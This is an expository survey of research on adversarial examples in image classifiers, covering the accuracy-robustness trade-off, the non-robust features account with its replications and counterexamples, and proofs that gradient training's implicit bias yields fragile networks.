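Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, otherwise −y

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy + noise with standard deviation 1

When d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. The average of all the weak features has mean 0.054y and standard deviation 0.018, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time.

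An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, about 0.108, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label. Their average is then centred on −0.054y, and its sign matches the label only 0.1% of the time. The same budget can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that sign stays at 95% accuracy.

No combination of the features avoids the problem. Consider inputs whose strong feature is −1 and whose weak features point to +1. Without an attacker, these nearly always belong to class +1, and the strong feature is misleading. But an attacked input from class −1 with a correct strong feature looks the same, and such inputs are 19 times as common. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the misleading cases therefore lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. Going from 95% to 99% accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 76 points, to at most 19%. In general, a classifier with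 clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ.

This limit holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly, whereas in Schmidt and colleagues' model, enough examples produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger, a support vector machine trained in the ordinary way has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

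Adversarial examples for this dataset also transfer between classifiers trained on separate data, which mostly doesn't happen in Schmidt and colleagues' model. Every highly accurate classifier has to use the weak features, so the same shift makes all of them misclassify.

Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on real data to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding weaker pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness. Because the training method stayed the same and only the available features changed, this is good causal evidence, though only for a linear classifier.

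On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 again lowered clean accuracy, from 92.20% to 79.57%. When half of each training batch was clean, clean accuracy rose by five points and robust accuracy fell by four.

### Is the trade-off real?

Stutz and colleagues objected that the attacker in this dataset doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, because the perturbation can change which label is most probable. The objection is correct for the numbers above. In a typical attacked input, the weak features favour the wrong label by about 66 million to one, while the strong feature favours the right one by 19 to one, so anyone who knew the distribution would choose the attacker's label. The dataset resembles photographs only if people judge photographs by something like the strong feature and can't see the weak ones.

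*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off between the two is "not intrinsic" and comes from the limits of current training methods. In standard datasets, images from different classes are far enough apart that some classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. Later results support this conclusion, at least for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, less than three points below Carmon and colleagues' ordinary network.

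A robust classifier can exist even if ordinary training never finds it. The claim that networks learn fragile predictive patterns therefore doesn't depend on an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### What counts as a non-robust feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, a group that included Tsipras, tested this claim on photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, with y = ±1 and E denoting the average over the data:

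- A feature is **ρ-useful** if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0.
- It is **γ-robustly useful** if E[ minimum over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where γ > 0.
- It is a **useful, non-robust feature** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but an attacker can push the second average below zero.

In the dataset above, the rescaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, and the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90. Under attack, these values fall to −0.95 and 0.79. Ordinary training depends only on the values without an attack.

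The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. The sum of a robust, predictive feature and a fragile one that predicts nothing can meet the definition. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and relied on their experiments to rule it out.

### Keeping only the robust features

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

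1. Adversarially train a network on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be the activations of its last hidden layer, from which it computes the class scores.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random.
3. Change the pixels of this second image over 1,000 gradient steps until its activations are as close as possible to g(x).
4. Save the result with the label y.

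The new image looks to the robust network much like x. Patterns that the robust network ignores come from the randomly chosen image, so they should carry no information about y. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another dataset in the same way from the activations of an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both datasets without any adversarial training and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

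| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control shows that the editing procedure alone doesn't make a network robust, so the robustness must come from what the adversarially trained network preserved in the images. The robustness also held up when Ilyas and colleagues attacked with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, but AutoAttack didn't exist yet, so they couldn't test against it.

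Much of the robustness was still lost. Ilyas and colleagues examined a network trained on a version of the dataset whose images started from noise. Its robust accuracy was 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on new images edited in the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test images. So the loss came partly from a failure to generalise and partly from the difference between edited and ordinary images.

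The experiment refutes the view that ordinary training produces fragile networks regardless of the data, but the training method may still contribute to the fragility. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked whether some training methods are prone to producing non-robust features, and compared the question to the chicken and the egg.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

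If non-robust features really predict labels, a network should be able to learn from them alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and used it to alter every training image:

1. Choose a target class t for the image.
2. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network classify the image as t, with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
3. Save the altered image with the label t.

In one dataset, D_rand, they chose t at random. In the other, D_det, t was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". To a person, the images look unchanged but mislabeled. They then trained new networks on these datasets and tested the networks on unaltered images with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad classes.

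| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new networks would have learned those quirks and done no better than guessing on real photographs. The results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set other researchers collected later, where the networks scored 55% and 44%.

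The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the dataset's 203 ImageNet classes are dogs. If each of these classes contributes equally to the test set, always answering "dog" would give 58% accuracy. A network trained on D_det wouldn't easily learn that answer, since the dogs in its training data carry another label. Still, its 64.4% accuracy is less impressive than a comparison with one-in-nine chance suggests.

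### Why the fixed rule is the stronger test

Success on D_rand might come partly from robust features that leak in through the perturbations. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Among the images labelled "cat", half are cats that stay at about +1 and half are dogs that the attack has moved to −0.9. The feature's average is therefore slightly above zero for images labelled "cat" and slightly below zero for images labelled "dog", and a network could learn from this small difference. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) used much the same example in *Discussion and Author Responses* to explain why they had built D_det.

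Under the fixed rule, every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, with a robust feature value of about −0.9, and every image labelled "dog" shows a cat, with a value of about +0.9. The robust feature is now strongly associated with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would misclassify ordinary photographs. An accuracy of 43.7% on those photographs must therefore come from something in the perturbations.

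Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the networks followed the fixed rule on clean test images, for example by calling a real cat a "deer":

| Network used to make D_det | Correct class | Next class in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the new network mostly learned to match visible features to the wrong labels. When they came from an ordinary network, it more often learned from features people can't see, even though the visible content of every training image consistently supported the other answer. This result is the strongest evidence for the account. The control with the adversarially trained network also suggests that the loophole in D_rand matters, since a D_rand made with that network still gave 25.2% accuracy.

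In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't come from useful features, so the success of D_det doesn't show that all of them do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are outside experiments like the one with D_det.

### Transfer between architectures

On this account, separately trained networks are vulnerable in the same directions because those directions come from the data. Two networks trained on different photographs of cats and dogs can learn the same fragile patterns, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools both.

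Some architectures may be better than others at learning the non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses. Ilyas and colleagues also predicted that these architectures would learn more from a D_det made with a ResNet-50 and, after ordinary training, would be fooled more often by adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50. They tested five architectures and found this pattern, even when they counted only the cases in which the tested network gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

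Five architectures are a small sample, and the result is only a correlation. Architectures that resemble ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for some other reason. But the two measures come from quite different procedures, and none of the earlier explanations gave a reason to expect them to correlate. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, credits the account with finally explaining transfer.

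### A mismatch between two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a simple model in which they could calculate vulnerability exactly. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The best classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it gives a large weight to a direction if the difference between the classes is large relative to the variance in that direction.

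Suppose the data have only two directions:

| | Broad direction | Narrow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Class centres | ±2 | ±0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy from this direction alone | 97.7% | almost 100% |
| Weight in the best classifier | 2 | 500 |

The best classifier relies almost entirely on the narrow direction. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 can move nearly any input far enough along that direction to change the classifier's answer. A classifier that used only the broad direction would still be 97.1% accurate.

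A step of 0.1 has the same length in either direction under the attacker's norm, but it is a tenth of the data's standard deviation in the broad direction and ten standard deviations in the narrow one. The Mahalanobis distance, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) for a step v, measures length relative to the data's spread. In this model, a non-robust feature is a direction in which a step is short by the attacker's norm but long by the Mahalanobis distance.

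Ilyas and colleagues proved that if the attacker pays a penalty C for the size of the perturbation, the attack raises the loss by

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of dimensions. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. With C = 4 and two directions of variance 1, the increase is about 1.6. With variances of 1.7 and 0.3, it is about 35. However, the loss here measures how improbable the input is under its own class, and an attack that raises it need not change the classifier's answer.

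Adversarial training in the model leaves μ as it is but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² )

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. The formula holds for small budgets and is exact only in the limit of many dimensions, but the two-direction example illustrates its effect. With λ = 10, the weights change from 2 and 500 to about 1.7 and 0.5. Clean accuracy falls from almost 100% to 97.8%, and accuracy under the same attack rises from nearly zero to about 97%.

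Adversarial training also reduces the angle between the gradient and the line between the class centres, from 88° to 15°. Following the gradient then moves an input almost straight towards the other class. This may explain why the gradients of robust networks make more visual sense.

The geometry is close to Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, but they suspected that overfitting caused the tilt in deep networks, whereas in the Gaussian model the tilt makes the classifier accurate. D_det is evidence that overfitting isn't the whole cause, because another network would learn nothing useful from a boundary that had only fitted noise.

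### Predictions, and a new definition of the problem

The mislabelled datasets provided a strong test of the account. Most researchers would have expected a network trained on them to fail, and that result would have cast serious doubt on the claim that adversarial perturbations contain predictive features. The robust dataset and the comparison of architectures also tested consequences of the account that nobody had checked. Researchers already knew about transfer, the trade-off with accuracy, the clearer gradients of robust networks and robust training's need for more data, so explaining these findings is weaker evidence for the account. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the need for more data to robust training discarding some of the information in each image.

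The account doesn't predict how accurate a network trained on D_det should be. It also doesn't identify the features or explain why patterns that look like noise should be so informative about cats and deer. Gorton and Lewis look for part of the answer in how a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

The account could also be circular. If a non-robust feature is defined as whatever a small perturbation reverses, attributing an adversarial example to one explains very little. The experiments avoid this by testing separately whether the features are useful on unaltered photographs.

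The account also changed what researchers meant by a failure. Earlier explanations mostly treated adversarial examples as defects, but Ilyas and colleagues called them "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". A tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. People choose the perturbation norm and budget, and they expect the classifier to ignore patterns they can't see, but the ordinary training objective doesn't require this. On this account, classifiers are fragile because some patterns that predict the label are not ones people want them to use.

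Under the non-robust features account, the network's answers are still wrong, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the attack and the label is supposed to record what people see. But the account changes the expected remedy. Better ordinary training might remove adversarial examples along with other errors if they were only defects. If they come from useful features, a network can become more accurate and remain just as fragile unless its designers specify which features it should ignore. Adversarial training does this indirectly, by making fragile features useless during training.

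Ilyas and colleagues likewise concluded that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't recognise, explaining its decisions in terms of features such as ears and tails will leave out part of what determines them.

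## Replications of and counterexamples to the non-robust features account

In May 2019, Ilyas and colleagues reported that a network could learn to recognise cats from photographs of birds labelled "cat". Researchers asked whether the result would replicate and what it meant. In response, the online machine-learning journal Distill ran an experiment in public review. Its editors invited comments from people already working on the results and from outside specialists, let the original team reply, and published everything together on 6 August. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces the six comments, most of which contain new experiments.

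Replication was a serious concern because researchers in this field have to act as both attacker and defender, and even careful ones can use a weak attack by accident. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first. Each wrote his own code and found that networks could learn the true classes from D_det, in which every image is labelled as the next class and perturbed towards it. Goh also reproduced D_rand, which uses random labels. Nakkiran got the effect easily in many settings, and he found that networks trained on the published robust dataset were somewhat robust. Nobody reported a failed replication, so the debate turned to what the results meant.

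### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

PGD follows the gradient towards a target class, and that gradient may contain real hints about the class. An attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane might make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran tried to remove such hints. He trained ten extra networks f₁, …, f₁₀ of the same design as the target network f, and had the attack minimise

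L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where t is the target class and y the true class. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. He then tested the examples on a newly trained network and also used them to build his own version of D_det:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | New network trained on the examples: true class | New network trained on the examples: next class |
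|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞ 8/255, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 2.5, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how the new network classified ordinary test photographs. After training on Nakkiran's examples, it almost never gave the true class. It mostly followed the rule in the training data that paired each visible class with a different label, so it called a cat a "deer". Nearly every image therefore has adversarial examples that fool one network but don't help another learn the true classes.

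The original team, with Logan Engstrom as first author, replied to each comment. They accepted Nakkiran's result and argued that it strengthened their explanation of transfer. In their comparison of five architectures, those that learned more from D_det were also easier to fool with transferred examples. Nakkiran's examples barely transfer and are nearly useless for learning, so they fit the same trend.

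The second term of Nakkiran's loss also rewards any pattern that raises the ten networks' confidence in the true class.

Those patterns then appear in images with the wrong label. The new network's failure therefore shows only that the examples don't teach the target class, and the perturbations may still contain some predictive patterns.

The replication with ordinary PGD also complicates one of the team's arguments. Their network trained on D_det followed the hidden patterns more often than the visible ones, by 43.7% to 16.2%, which they cited against the idea that PGD leaks only a little useful information. In Nakkiran's L∞ replication, the network followed the visible patterns more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The hidden patterns still had a clear effect, since a network using only visible features would have given the true class far less often, but networks don't always follow them more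 often than the visible ones.

Nakkiran also derived a way to sabotage training data by perturbing every image towards the next class while keeping its correct label. The resulting dataset is D_det with the labels renamed, so by symmetry a network trained on it should learn to classify cats as birds and dogs as deer. If the original figures carry over, it would give these shifted answers 43.7% of the time.

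Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested how common examples of Nakkiran's kind are among attacks not designed to produce them. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. For each successful attack, they measured how much the copies' average output changed, relative to the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the attack exploits a quirk of one network, and a value near 1 means that the copies' output changes about as much as it would for a real change of class. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of the weakest attacks scored near 0. With larger perturbation budgets, most attacks affected the copies too.

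Crawford and colleagues also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to the adversarial examples. Afterwards, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples still produced the target class, compared with 3.9% of examples made by Nakkiran's method, most of which went back to the correct class. Despite this difference, the researchers think the two kinds lie on a continuum. Their measure counts anything the copies share as a feature of the data, but networks with the same architecture and training could also share a defect.

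### Fragility from noisy labels

Nakkiran's second counterexample was a dataset with no non-robust features for a network to learn. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to every pixel value. A tenth of the labels are wrong. A classifier that only checks whether the average pixel value is above zero resists any L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.9.

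A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 images of squares, some wrongly labelled, fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, when it had learned the simple rule but hadn't yet memorised the wrong labels. Fitting a wrongly labelled white square among correctly labelled ones requires the network's output to change steeply over a short distance. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem about parameters also depends on fitting noisy labels.

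The squares experiment shows that overfitting can make a deep network vulnerable to adversarial examples even when the data has no non-robust features. It doesn't measure how much of the vulnerability of photograph classifiers comes from overfitting, and the D_det results are evidence that much of it has another cause.

Nakkiran went further and called the formal definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous", because every dataset has features that meet it. For example, suppose that for the squares, a feature f is +1 if the average value is above zero and −1 otherwise. A second feature, g, equals f but takes the opposite sign if any value lies more than 0.1 from both pure black and pure white. No image in the dataset triggers this exception, so g predicts the label exactly as well as f. But with 3,072 noisy values, nearly every image has one within 0.01 of the limit, and an attacker can flip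 g by pushing that value over. So g meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though the dataset has no fragile pattern in any ordinary sense.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a related problem with linear features. If f(x) = w·x has variance 1, its usefulness under an L2 attack is

E[ y·f(x) ] − ε‖w‖₂

A feature can qualify as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Suppose a robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and weights of length 1, and an unrelated, useless feature has weights of length 100. Adding 0.8 of the first to 0.6 of the second gives a feature with variance 1, a usefulness of 0.72 and weights of length about 60. At ε = 0.1, the combined feature's usefulness under attack is about −5.3.

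Goh's other construction is closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. He looked at the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. The fine-grained directions were less robust and less useful, and none was both useful and fragile by itself. Adding many of them together produced a feature that was both, much as in Tsipras and colleagues' dataset with thousands of weak features.

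Engstrom and colleagues replied that D_det rules out such contaminated features. An attack would reverse only the useless part of the feature, so a network trained on the resulting images would fail on real photographs. This answers Goh well, and it also works against g, since nothing suggests that a new network would learn such a contrived rule. But the account then depends on the experiments, which measure what patterns networks learn, rather than on the definition.

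### How much do robust features leak?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier can learn from the robust features that leak into D_rand through the perturbations. He took ten linear features, provably robust to L2 perturbations of 0.25, from a robust linear classifier of CIFAR-10. He then trained a linear classifier on each mislabelled dataset using only those ten features.

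The classifier trained on D_rand was 23.5% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and the one trained on D_det was 6.81%, compared with 10% for guessing. Goh therefore found no leakage in D_det, where robust features point to the wrong class.

He compared these results with totals of 88% and 44%, but those totals seem to come from different datasets. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* reports 43.7% accuracy for D_det on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for D_rand on Restricted ImageNet. Its CIFAR-10 figure for D_rand is 63.3%. Robust features can therefore account for at least 37% of the accuracy on D_rand, not 27%. After subtracting the ten percentage points expected from random guessing, the share is about a quarter.

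Goh called this a weak lower bound because a deep network could extract more from robust features than the ten linear ones contain. But he certified those features as robust only to perturbations half as large as the ones in the dataset. Either way, D_rand is poor evidence of how much networks can learn from non-robust features alone.

### Learning from other wrong labels

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on just these unaltered images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

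In another version of the experiment, Wallace used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits to label photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these photographs and labels then classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly.

He interpreted both results as distillation, in which a second network learns from a first network's outputs and ends up behaving similarly. On this view, D_rand and D_det work because the perturbations and labels carry information about the first network.

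A linear classifier shows how small perturbations can carry so much. Suppose the first classifier has weights w, and an attacker moves each image xᵢ by ε towards a random label tᵢ = ±1. A new learner that adds up label times image gets

Σ tᵢxᵢ + nε · w/‖w‖

The random signs make the images largely cancel, while the perturbations all add up in the direction of w. For 50,000 images of length 14 and a perturbation budget of 0.5, the signed sum of the images has a length of about 3,100, and the sum of the perturbations has a length of 25,000. The learner therefore recovers w almost exactly, even if w classifies new images poorly. Under a fixed rule like D_det's, the images no longer cancel, so visible features compete with the perturbations.

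Wallace's smallest experiment illustrates the same point with a neural network. He randomly labeled 32 random points in a square, so there was no general pattern to find, and trained a network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on the first one's adversarial examples with their wrong labels, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly.

So learning from adversarial examples doesn't by itself prove that they contain useful features. Engstrom and colleagues replied that distillation of features is exactly their hypothesis, because a network that copies the first network's fragile patterns can classify new photographs only if those patterns are useful on them. They added that Nakkiran's examples are also labeled with the first network's own answers, yet a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes.

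The reply works for D_det, because its networks were tested on photographs that neither had seen. But Wallace's experiments make the original result less surprising, because they show that wrong labels from a trained network often contain a lot of information. A researcher who knew this beforehand would have been less confident that D_rand would fail.

Later theoretical work also supports the non-robust features account. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained on mutually perpendicular examples. They proved that under mild conditions, learning from perturbations gives the same decision boundary as learning from ordinary examples, except in certain regions. Even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial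 Perturbations* (2024) extends the analysis to wide networks and drops the restriction on the data.

These proofs explain why the mislabelled datasets work, at least for simple networks, and suggest that the effect isn't limited to photographs. If a network can learn from perturbations regardless of the data, then the perturbations pass on what the first network learned, and the separate test on new images is needed to show whether that was useful.

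### Two worlds

Engstrom and colleagues organised their replies around two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples come from overfitting, high dimension or some other defect, and exploit directions irrelevant to classifying natural images. In World 2, they reverse features that help classify natural images.

Nakkiran argued that we live in both worlds at once, with PGD mostly finding features and his own attack finding bugs. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and listed two claims that they said they had never intended to make:

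- **"Adversarial examples cannot be bugs."** Their point was only that removing bugs won't remove all adversarial examples.
- **"Adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset."** A dataset may contain useful, fragile features that only some architectures can learn.

Readers had good reason to think otherwise. The paper's title suggests the broader claim, and its text calls vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features" and contrasts such features with statistical anomalies. The replies say only that vulnerability "can arise" from useful features, which is a narrower thesis. The experiments had never supported more than this narrower thesis, so the clarification left the evidence intact while withdrawing the claim that the account was the whole explanation.

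Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer raised a different objection in the Distill discussion. They saw non-robust features as a special case of a known problem, that models rely on superficial correlations and fail when these change. For example, networks can learn to classify photographs from fine detail that people hardly notice. Hendrycks and Gilmer wanted the field to study robustness to many kinds of change instead of focusing on tiny perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with the wider goal, but said that most researchers had treated fragility to noise as a defect that better models would fix. The objection concerns how new and broad the account is, and if anything it makes the account more plausible.

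*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images that robust models classify better than standard models do, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard models on these images. A feature that helps on average can still hurt on particular images, even without an attacker. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the non-robust features account to medical scans.

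The sixth comment, by Reiichiro Nakano, concerned style transfer, in which a program repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by matching a network's internal features. Style transfer works well with VGG, an older network, but usually fails with a ResNet. Nakano found it works with an adversarially trained ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then measured how far a small perturbation could move each layer's output, relative to the usual distance between the outputs for two images, and found VGG's first few layers almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. The result supports a link between robust features and what people see, but it has little bearing on where adversarial examples come from.

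### The same images, learned differently

If fragile features belong to the data, we might expect networks that learn from the same images in other ways to use them too. Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' method, and trained networks on them with three kinds of self-supervised learning, which doesn't use labels. One kind matches altered copies of the same image, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's output and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original images.

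The lowest ratio across all the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, although the non-robust features work well in ordinary supervised training. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and aren't "real" features. That conclusion depends on a new, stricter definition, under which a feature has to be useful for every learning method. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed only that the features predict labels, and a method trained without labels is less likely to learn them. The transfer result is more damaging to their account, because it shows that training on the same photographs isn't enough to give two networks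 the same weaknesses, so the data alone can't explain why adversarial examples transfer.

They also ran AutoAttack on networks trained on the robust dataset. At an L2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was about 19%, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported for a different network. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual limit, it was about 12%. At the full 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features, which would explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues think that the model is a second source of vulnerability, and that changing the data can't remove it without also changing how the network learns.

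## Training algorithms that favour fragile solutions

Networks that learn from the same photographs by different methods share few adversarial examples, so the photographs alone can't determine a network's weaknesses. The training algorithm may matter too. A large network can fit its training images in many ways, and gradient descent tends to reach only some of them, which researchers call its implicit bias. They usually regard this bias as helpful because the resulting networks tend to classify new images correctly. Since 2020 several groups have proved that, in simple settings, it also leads to fragile networks even though robust ones would fit the data equally well.

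### Small parameters and large distances

The best-understood case is a two-layer ReLU network N trained on two classes, y = ±1, with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·N(x))). This loss never reaches zero, and once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its parameters lowers the loss further, so they grow without limit. Scaling them all up by the same factor doesn't change how the network classifies any input, so its classifications depend only on the parameters' proportions.

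Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved where those proportions end up if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. They approach a solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

or at least a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum. Training therefore tends towards small parameters θ that still give every example a score of 1 or more on the correct side. In a linear classifier this is good for robustness, because the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example.

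In a two-layer network it can do the opposite, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrated with a small example. With d = 3,072, it has 3,072 training inputs, half from each class. Each input has one non-zero value, √d or about 55.4, in a position of its own. Two networks with one hidden unit per position both give every input a score of exactly +1 or −1, as its label requires:

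| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a unit when its position holds the value v | max(0, 2v/√d − 1) | max(0, v/√d) |
| Sum of squared parameters | 6,148 | 3,073 |
| L2 perturbation that changes the answer | at least 27.7 | 2.8 is enough |

In network A, a unit stays at zero until its value passes 27.7, so a small perturbation affects only the unit that is already active. Network B has no such threshold. An attacker can add 0.072 in each of the 1,536 positions that belong to the other class. The unit at each position then outputs only 0.0013, but together these units output 2, which turns a score of 1 into −1. Network B has the smaller parameters, so it is the better solution by the criterion above.

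Vardi and colleagues proved a general version for training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A robust network exists for such data, but training can converge only to fragile ones, whatever their width or starting weights. Moving any training example a distance of about √(d/m) along a single direction, the sum of the m training inputs each multiplied by its label, changes the network's answer.

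The theorem applies only to the training examples, and only when there are few of them. Even if the examples are exactly perpendicular to one another, there can be at most (d + 1)/3 of them, which is 1,024 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Adding up the clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs and much larger training sets by assuming that the data form clusters.

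Suppose a dataset has 100 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 50 from each class. The cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length 55.4, and the inputs lie almost exactly at the centres. Any two centres are 78.4 apart, so an ideal classifier would withstand any perturbation shorter than 39.2.

A linear classifier can use as its weights the sum of the centres, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, divided by d. It gives every centre a score of exactly +1 or −1. A step of only 5.5 in the direction opposite to the weights lowers the score of any positive input to zero. The step changes the input by 0.55 along each of the 100 centres, or 1% of a centre's length, so the input's own cluster now contributes 0.99 to the score and the other 99 contribute −0.01 each. The reverse step raises the score of any negative input to zero. The linearity hypothesis relies on the same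 arithmetic, applied to pixels instead of clusters.

A network with a separate hidden unit for each cluster resists the attack. Each unit stays at zero until the input reaches at least halfway along that cluster's centre, so moving 1% of the way along the other centres activates none of their units. In this example the network withstands any perturbation shorter than 27.7.

Frei and colleagues proved that such a network still withstands perturbations of size √d/8 when the clusters have some spread. They also proved that gradient training reaches a different network, which classifies nearly all new inputs correctly but changes its output under a perturbation of size about √(d/k), where k is the number of clusters. Like the linear classifier, the trained network responds to all k directions at once, although it isn't linear.

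The fragile direction depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so two networks trained on separate samples from the same clusters would share it. This explains transfer better than leftover random weights do, since those differ between networks.

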